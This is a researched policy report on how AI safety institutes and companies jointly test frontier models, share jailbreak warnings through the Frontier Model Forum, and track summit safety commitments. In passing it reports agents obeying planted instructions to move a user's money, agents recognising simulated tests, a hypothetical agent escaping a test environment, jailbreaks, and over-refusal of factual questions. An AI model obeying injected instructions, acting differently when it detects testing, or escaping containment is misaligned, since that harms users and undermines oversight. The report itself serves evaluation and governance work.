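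The second exercise tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes kept the results comparable. The institutes chose prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran every language on one software platform, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups. Another AI model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the institutes then graded them too, and the human grade counted where the two differed.

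On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of it. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them responded acceptably to only about half. But on privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

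The most widely useful finding was that the automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of the answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, and on more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the grader had scored only the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the model explained what such a test requires and suggested getting legal advice. The grader accepted this answer, but the human did not. In Japanese, the rate of disagreement was larger than the gap between languages that the institutes wanted to measure, so a tester who relied on the grader alone could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

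Human graders are an imperfect standard too. Most languages had only a few, and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Local law also affects what a test measures. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found that some prompts no longer tested malicious use under Canadian law.

The third exercise moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that part in full. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but the agent came across a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions had no real effects.

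One model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent, far below the scores for conversation. These scores reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed some tasks if it could not use its tools. Translation caused some failures too, because an agent might not find what it needed if a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. With only 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 46 percent by about eight points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little.

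Automated graders did worse on these tasks than on conversations. One grader disagreed with humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The averages were about 23 and 28 percent, according to *International joint testing exercise*, the summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. The graders were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, though, both were stricter than the humans.

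In at least seven of the English tasks, the agent appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. In one of them, it created a false identity as asked but urged the user to treat such simulations responsibly. The institutes recommend more realistic tools, which would make tests harder to recognise and prevent some of the technical failures.

Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia changed one setting at a time in the hacking challenges. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no more successes. Making the answers more random worsened one model's results but hardly affected the other's, so testing models with identical settings is not always fair. Faults in the test computers turned up in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that agents failed, which may have made the models look less capable than they were.

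These exercises changed how the institutes work. After the second one, they began hiding the automated grades from the human graders to avoid influencing them, and they added a second automated grader. Developers have at least noticed the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the second exercise, though this does not show that any developer now tests differently.

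### What the members have agreed on

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first common guidance, *Best Practice*. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guidance document, and is for independent testers who use existing automated tests.

Under the guidance, testers should always score models with the same criteria and graders, but they may vary how they question a model depending on the purpose. They should hold everything constant when comparing how two models respond to one particular prompt, but give each model the prompts and settings that suit it when finding out the most it can do. By this standard, the three SQuAD2.0 scores from 2024 measured different things and should not have been ranked together.

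A team that tunes its prompts on the same questions it later reports results on will overstate what the model can do. The guidance recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 percent of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run. It also recommends checking automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample and keeping complete logs. Testers should also record the model's version and provider, because the same model can perform differently when another company hosts it.

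The document gives governments little direct help in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. It omits much of what matters most for that decision, including agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps somebody carry out a harmful task. It also gives no advice on interpreting results. There is a case for starting with automated tests, since new testers are likely to begin with them, and the members plan to cover agents next.

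Members had listed five open questions earlier in 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They did not agree on:

- whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to test first when money and time are short
- how much to publish
- how flexible a standard report should be
- how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

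UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that three institutes have since proposed. France's institute advises testers to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. Canada's recommends publishing as much as possible but withholding dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks. Singapore's covers how to build realistic tests for whole systems. Nobody yet has a good way to measure whether a model has recognised that it is being tested when it doesn't state this.

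### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a simpler arrangement in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models that would have blocked the tests, and both published their results on August 27. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were generally easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which avoided many errors but made the models less useful.

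Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. It found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

The two companies had the same trouble comparing models as the governments did. In one of OpenAI's tests, people had developed the prompts by probing particular models, so the test could miss weaknesses found only in other models. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude performed as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results.

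It is hard to show that the exercise changed either company's models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it released that August, was less prone to flattery, false statements and misuse. But it said that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its existing research priorities, so it would probably have worked on them anyway. OpenAI singled out Claude's refusals as the point that needed Anthropic's attention. OpenAI benefited more clearly from seeing its models in situations that its own tests did not emphasise, such as whistleblowing. Researchers from both companies worked together again that October in the attack on 12 published defences.

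OpenAI thought standard testing tools would make joint tests easier to repeat, and named the British and American institutes as bodies that could help. A funder could pay for such tools at modest cost, and any two developers could then use them.

### Whether a joint test has changed a release

The government institutes ran their joint exercises to improve their methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that customers were already using, so neither effort was designed to affect releases. An earlier joint test, in 2024, was more likely to affect one because UK AISI and US AISI, the British and American institutes, gave Anthropic their findings on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it came out on October 22. No public evidence links those findings to any change in the release.

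Government action changed AI model releases in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

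GPT-5.6 is the strongest evidence that shared testing can affect a release, but it is ambiguous because OpenAI held the model back for fear of an order and might not have delayed it otherwise. The tests may have helped persuade officials to let the release go ahead. A project that wants its tests to affect releases should agree with the developer in advance on who will receive the results, how long before the launch they will receive them, and which result would postpone it.

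### Two plans for testing before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline and reviewed it with the companies on August 4. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It leaves out open models, which anyone can download.

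The Next Web reported that the White House has classified the benchmarks and thresholds. Secrecy prevents developers from training models on the test questions, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good and institutes in other countries from repeating them. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith instead of evidence that others can verify. Under the Canadian institute's approach, the government could publish its methods and thresholds and keep only the dangerous test questions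 secret.

The other plan is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on July 14, 2026. It proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release for testing for deception and dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

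Unlike the White House plan, this one would apply to open models and to models from any country. Hassabis expects that within 18 months open models could have today's dangerous cyber abilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones. If he is right, a scheme that tests only closed models will miss a growing part of the danger. But testers cannot recall a model that its developer has already posted online, and a foreign developer may see no reason to wait for an American test.

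Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's proposal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Their support makes the body easier to launch but also raises the question of who would control it. Hassabis would give independent members a majority on its board, though the industry would still pay for the body. At the G7 summit in June, AI executives had offered to set common standards with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting on condition that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that the standards were enforceable. The same conditions would strengthen Hassabis's plan. Amodei prefers a government agency that can block unsafe models, similar to the one that regulates American aviation.

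Hassabis hoped the body would start work before the end of 2026, which was less than four weeks away in early December. Even if it opened by then, its first stage would be voluntary, so a developer could skip the tests or release a model that had done badly in them.

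## Sharing warnings between companies

Companies discover many weaknesses only after a model is on sale. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models, and a quick warning lets the rivals block it before criminals use it there. Six large American companies agreed in March 2025 to share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they support. The Forum says the exchange has made models safer, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check this.

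### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title by who tells whom, when and why. People often use the three terms interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | A company tells an authority | The company's own teams work with outside specialists and those affected |
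| When | Continuously, ideally before any harm | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as the company notices the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Stopping the damage and repairing it |

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and into another company's network. Its developer responds by shutting the agent down and calling in forensic specialists. The developer reports the incident by formally notifying a public authority, which some American state laws require. It shares information by telling rival developers which weakness the agent used, so that they can fix the same weakness.

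Confusing these activities can do damage. If joining a sharing group exposes a company to new reporting duties, the company will share less. A reporting deadline that leaves no time to find the cause produces unreliable reports. A law that requires companies to report incidents does not provide staff to deal with them.

The Forum also wants the law to define reportable incidents precisely and leave lesser events, including many near misses, to voluntary channels. This could help officials, who may overlook a serious report among thousands of trivial ones. But it would also give the Forum's members fewer legal duties, and the Forum runs a voluntary channel itself. Near misses can be the earliest sign of a new danger, so a government that leaves them to industry needs another way to learn about them.

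### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its three mandates are to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance safety research (partly through the AI Safety Fund), and to help companies, governments and others share information. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute to the Forum's work. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

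The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal shares of the larger sum, each would pay $500,000, a tiny fraction of what it spends on AI. Each member has one of its employees on the six-person board. Four of these employees work in policy or global affairs, though the exchange is meant for the teams that build technical defences.

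### How the agreement works

The Forum started with something simpler than a standing exchange. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports, the Forum helped to alert researchers at the other member companies. Meanwhile it spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what they could share and which legal protections they needed. All the members then signed the agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which appeared on March 28, 2025. It covers three kinds of information, with a focus on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks:

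- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that make a model unsafe or insecure, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A warning might describe the attacker, the method or the traces that an attack leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

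A member can use the information it receives only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, it can improve its monitoring, design new tests, repair its own systems, or train a model on artificial examples that correct a known safety gap. If a company learns that a rival's model has become dangerously good at hacking, it may build a test for that ability but may not use the information to make a better product. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The limit on use is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a company cannot easily tell what a rival's engineers have done with an idea.

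Members benefit mainly from other members' warnings. Suppose each of the six companies finds ten jailbreaks a year that also work on the others' models. If the other five share theirs, a company receives 50 warnings a year whether or not it shares its own. Because the agreement is voluntary, a company can keep receiving warnings without sharing any until the others notice and lose patience.

Some warnings are also riskier for a company to share than others. A company can block a jailbreak on its own model before telling anyone, and its rivals cannot sell what they learn. Disclosing a dangerous new capability is riskier because competitors learn how far the company has got. If members are withholding anything, it is most likely information about such capabilities.

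### What members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or computer security that could serve harmless or dangerous ends. In May the Forum added that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

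That is a claim of changed behaviour, but the Forum does not disclose how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them or what the recipients fixed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies exchange warnings every day or have shared only a few files. It is also unclear how much difference the agreement made. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing some of their findings, so their rivals would have learned part of this anyway, though perhaps later and in less detail.

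Such a channel exists for events like the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents. On September 10, no title in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* mentioned them. OpenAI may well have warned the other members privately, but a funder cannot find out.

### Warnings about model copying

The best-known use of the Forum concerns adversarial distillation, which threatens the companies' business as well as safety. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns about outsiders who covertly distill the companies' models, usually in breach of the terms of use.

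On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors. Pooling information makes sense because a copier can spread its questions over many accounts and several companies, so no single company sees the whole pattern.

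The cooperation was narrower than the headline suggests. In June the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional hearing that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify copying, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all, according to a transcript published by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. At the same hearing, Google's head of threat intelligence, Sandra Joyce, described a more specific result than any the Forum has published. In January Google took down a network that disguised where internet traffic came from, disrupting more than 500 groups that had used it for copying models and other schemes.

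Safety is a serious reason to act against copying, because a copied model can acquire its teacher's abilities without the safeguards. If the copier releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. Meserole said that the gap between leading American models and foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6, and that he did not think the growth of copying was unrelated. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also points to possible military uses of the copies and argues that the companies' own defences are necessary but insufficient.

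But the companies would object to copying even if it were safe, because a Chinese copy that kept every safeguard of the American original would still take customers from the company that built the original. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, presents the cooperation as a defence against industrial espionage. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) noted that people largely accept distillation by researchers as long as the researchers are not building commercial rivals, a rule based on competition rather than danger.

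The sharing is therefore probably both safety cooperation and commercial defence. It suggests that rivals will use a common channel against a shared competitor, but it is weak evidence that they will share warnings that embarrass them or cost them sales. A better test would be whether a member told the others about a dangerous failure in its own unreleased model. Using the Forum against Chinese firms may also make it harder to include Chinese developers in the exchange later, whatever their governments agree about incidents.

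### What older systems let outsiders check

In its founding announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, the Forum promised to follow best practices for disclosing flaws in fields such as cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes the details later, so that outsiders can see whether the maker fixed it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited.

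Such openness can reveal failure. Jack Cable, who heads the software security company Corridor, told the June hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 software flaws found with its Mythos model, and that only 6 percent, or about 90, had been fixed. Cable's company sells tools for preventing flaws, so he has an interest in stressing how slow repairs are, and some of the disclosures may have been recent. Still, the two numbers show that repair was the bottleneck. Anthropic's effort would have looked like a complete success if it had published only the number of warnings. The Forum doesn't publish how many warnings pass through its own exchange or how many of the flaws are fixed.

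Confidential reports can still be open to outside scrutiny, as they are in aviation. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and puts reports in a database that anyone can search. Researchers can use the database to see which problems recur, though not to prove that the reports made flying safer.

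The Forum has better reasons for secrecy than an airline, since a working jailbreak is itself dangerous. But each year it could publish the number of warnings, the typical time between discovering a flaw and warning the other members, and the share of warnings that led to a fix. These figures would not help an attacker or reveal which company made a mistake.

Such totals would mean more if companies agreed on what counts as serious. FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Gleave, tests models for many developers before release. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that without a common standard, even an established tester like FAR.AI faces companies that listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

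Two proposals in 2026 addressed the dispute about severity. Anthropic worked on a severity scale for jailbreaks with the partners in Glasswing, its project for finding and fixing software flaws, and published an early draft when it brought Claude Fable 5 back into service. In November the Forum proposed its own scale, similar to the one security experts use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). If members adopt the scale, the Forum could report how many severe jailbreaks they shared and how many they fixed.

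### Who checks the Forum

The Forum's members fund it, sit on its board and supply the warnings, and the Forum itself reports that the exchange works. Bill Gates said in September 2026, speaking about the AI industry in general, that self-regulation was not enough. His objection applies with some force to a body that assesses its own results.

The closest thing to a reply is in Meserole's written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), which states that the Forum has a policy against lobbying and that Meserole would inform the debate without advocating particular measures. This does not address the criticism, because a body can refrain from lobbying and still describe its own work too favourably. The testimony also advises policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, which favours the Forum. There are good arguments for this advice, since trust takes time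 to build, but they would be stronger if an independent auditor had examined the existing channel and published a judgement.

### Beyond the six members

In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and exploring exchanges with governments. Its list of publications on September 10 included no announcement of a new participant, and it seems not to have announced one by early December. The members have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government, but these do not connect them to developers outside the Forum.

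Three of the six members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration, as Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Like Hassabis's proposal, the plan is modelled on FINRA. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, though its enforcement powers remain unclear.

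Companies that sent their incident reports to this body would be reporting to an organisation that some of them had created. They might be more candid with it than with a regulator, but the public would not get the oversight that incident reporting is supposed to provide. The body would also need to reach companies other than its founders. Hugging Face, a victim of the summer's break-ins, is not a member of the Forum, so even a perfect exchange among the six companies would not have warned it.

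## Winning public promises and checking whether they are kept

Outsiders cannot tell whether members of the Frontier Model Forum keep their agreement, because the warnings they exchange are confidential. Public promises are easier to check, since anyone can compare their text with what a company later publishes. Governments have collected such promises from AI companies since 2023, mainly at the White House and at international summits, and several research groups have scored how well companies kept them. Companies have mostly kept the promises that required little of them, but their record on more demanding ones is much worse. There is no penalty for breaking any of these promises.

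### How a summit produces a promise

The host of a summit chooses the subject and the guests. The host's officials, or an outside body, draft a text and negotiate it with the guests, usually before anyone arrives. After the guests sign, somebody has to check whether they keep their promises.

The newest set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, took about two months to negotiate. King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences, drafted ten principles for developing AI responsibly. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 4, 2026).

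Governments have held four AI summits of this kind. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023 and invited China as well as its allies. South Korea and Britain hosted the second together, France the third and India the fourth.

| Summit | Signed the governments' declaration | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |
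| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States and the UK | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

China signed at Bletchley, held back in Seoul and signed again in Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts. Britain had started the series but refused to sign in Paris, saying that the text lacked practical clarity and did not deal with national security well enough. The United States also refused in Paris, then signed in New Delhi, a change that Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls noteworthy. (The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is a different text, from a separate coalition.)

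The Delhi declaration probably attracted so many signatures because it required so little of the governments that signed it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration supports "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but includes no concrete commitments. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) likewise found no mechanism for holding signatories to its principles. A government can sign such a text without changing what it does, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of a summit's success.

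Promises by companies avoid part of this problem, because a company can sign something its government will not. In Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the companies' commitments although China did not join the governments' declaration. Two more Chinese developers signed the commitments later.

Follow-up is the weakest step, partly because each summit has a new host that wants results of its own. The official titles changed from a "safety" summit at Bletchley to an "action" summit in Paris and an "impact" summit in New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next one in 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. The Swiss government could make up for some of the missed follow-up with little effort by asking every company that signed in Seoul to report publicly on what it has done since.

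### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the most specific promises to come out of the series. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They agreed to do the following:

- assess the risks of their models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it
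- explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold
- hold back a model completely if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds
- publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France
- be open about how they carry out the commitments.

A company might, for example, set its threshold at a model that could give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the company would have to add safeguards. If the safeguards didn't work, it would have to stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the signatories' promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in that case.

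According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework about a month after the deadline, though xAI's was a draft. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight signatories still had no framework.

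The summit did not prompt three of the 12 frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before it. Of the other 17 companies, nine published their first framework in the ten months after the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. This timing is good evidence that the promise changed the companies' behaviour, or at least made them act sooner. It also suggests that including a fixed date in such a text is more useful than adding another principle.

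### Turning a vague promise into a score

The White House obtained an earlier set of promises from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September. Apple signed in July 2024. The text contains eight commitments but no way to check whether companies keep them. The commitments include testing models for dangers, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and reporting publicly on what models can do.

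In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

In the seventh commitment, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. This promise was too broad to check as a whole, so the researchers made each part a separate criterion. For the first part, a company had to name its trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. OpenAI's results were as follows.

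| Criterion | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|
| Empowers its trust and safety team | 0 |
| Advances AI safety research | 1 |
| Advances privacy | 1 |
| Protects children | 1 |
| Total | 3 of 4, or 75 percent |

Only Google and Inflection got the point for their teams. The evidence included safety checks built into the steps before a launch and permission for the team to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI got zero because it had published too little to show that its team had such powers, though the team may have had them.

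The scoring would have been almost unnecessary if the companies had promised to name the team by a certain date, and to publish its size and the rule under which it can delay a release. Anyone could have checked those three points in an afternoon.

The average score across all 30 criteria was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. Every company reported what its models can do, which it would want to tell customers anyway. The average score for the security of model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. They could have disclosed more, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three security criteria through public documents, though it is sensible to withhold some details that could help a thief.

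Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The two scorers at first agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores, which leaves about seven disputed criteria per company, and the scores of OpenAI and Anthropic differ by only one criterion. Companies that make no images or audio also got full marks on the four criteria, out of 30, for labelling AI-generated images and audio. If those four were excluded, such a company with a score of 50 percent would drop to 42 percent.

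The scores also do not show how much the promises achieved. The researchers searched for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, half a year before the first signatures, so they may have credited some practices that predated the promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, although both groups had at least 15 months to carry out the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. A stronger study would score the same companies before and after they signed and compare them with similar companies that did not sign.

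### What the frameworks commit companies to

Companies can satisfy part of the Seoul promise by publishing a safety framework, even one with almost no substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

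The researchers acknowledge that these standards may be too demanding for an industry that has managed such risks for only a few years. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of any rival on each criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting what competitors already do, without waiting for new research.

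The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a role like an executive in charge of risk. Banks commonly have both, so the newness of AI is a weak excuse for lacking them.

The study measured what companies wrote, and a company's practices could be better or worse than its document. The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, covers both. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from testing to the protection of whistleblowers. They used public documents up to June 3, 2026, and answers from the five companies that returned a questionnaire. The table combines their grades with the index's findings on three sets of promises.

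| Company | Framework promised in Seoul | Hiroshima report | EU code of practice | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published | Yes | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | Published | No | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not published | No | No public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | No public position | D− |
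| xAI | Published | No | Signed the safety and security chapter | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Not published | No | Signed | F |

In the most recent compliance figures for the Seoul commitments available in early December 2026, five of the seven signatories in the index had published a framework. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of theirs into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still doing so. No outsider has confirmed these answers.

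The grades depend on the judgement of experts, who could weight the indicators as they liked. Companies also earn credit on two of the indicators for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. The columns on published documents are more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check them.

### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

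In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of its Hiroshima AI Process, named after that year's summit in Japan. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, in which companies describe their own conduct by answering a common set of questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

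Nineteen companies had their first reports published that April, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says the first round eventually brought in 25 reports. Most described policies in general terms and gave few figures. Some covered a single model and others a whole company, so readers could not easily compare them, according to a summary by the Mexican university centre Observatorio Global UDLAP. The OECD does not certify what companies write, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says that a listing on the OECD's website is not an endorsement.

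Participation still has some value. Companies told the Japanese ministry that taking part helped them internally, and a published answer can embarrass a company that later acts differently. But the companies that most need scrutiny can decline to take part. Meta, xAI and Mistral are all based in G7 countries, and none had submitted a report by June 2026. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire that month and asked for reports by September 1 for its next review. The review would be more useful if it listed the large developers that did not respond.

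### Why promises fail

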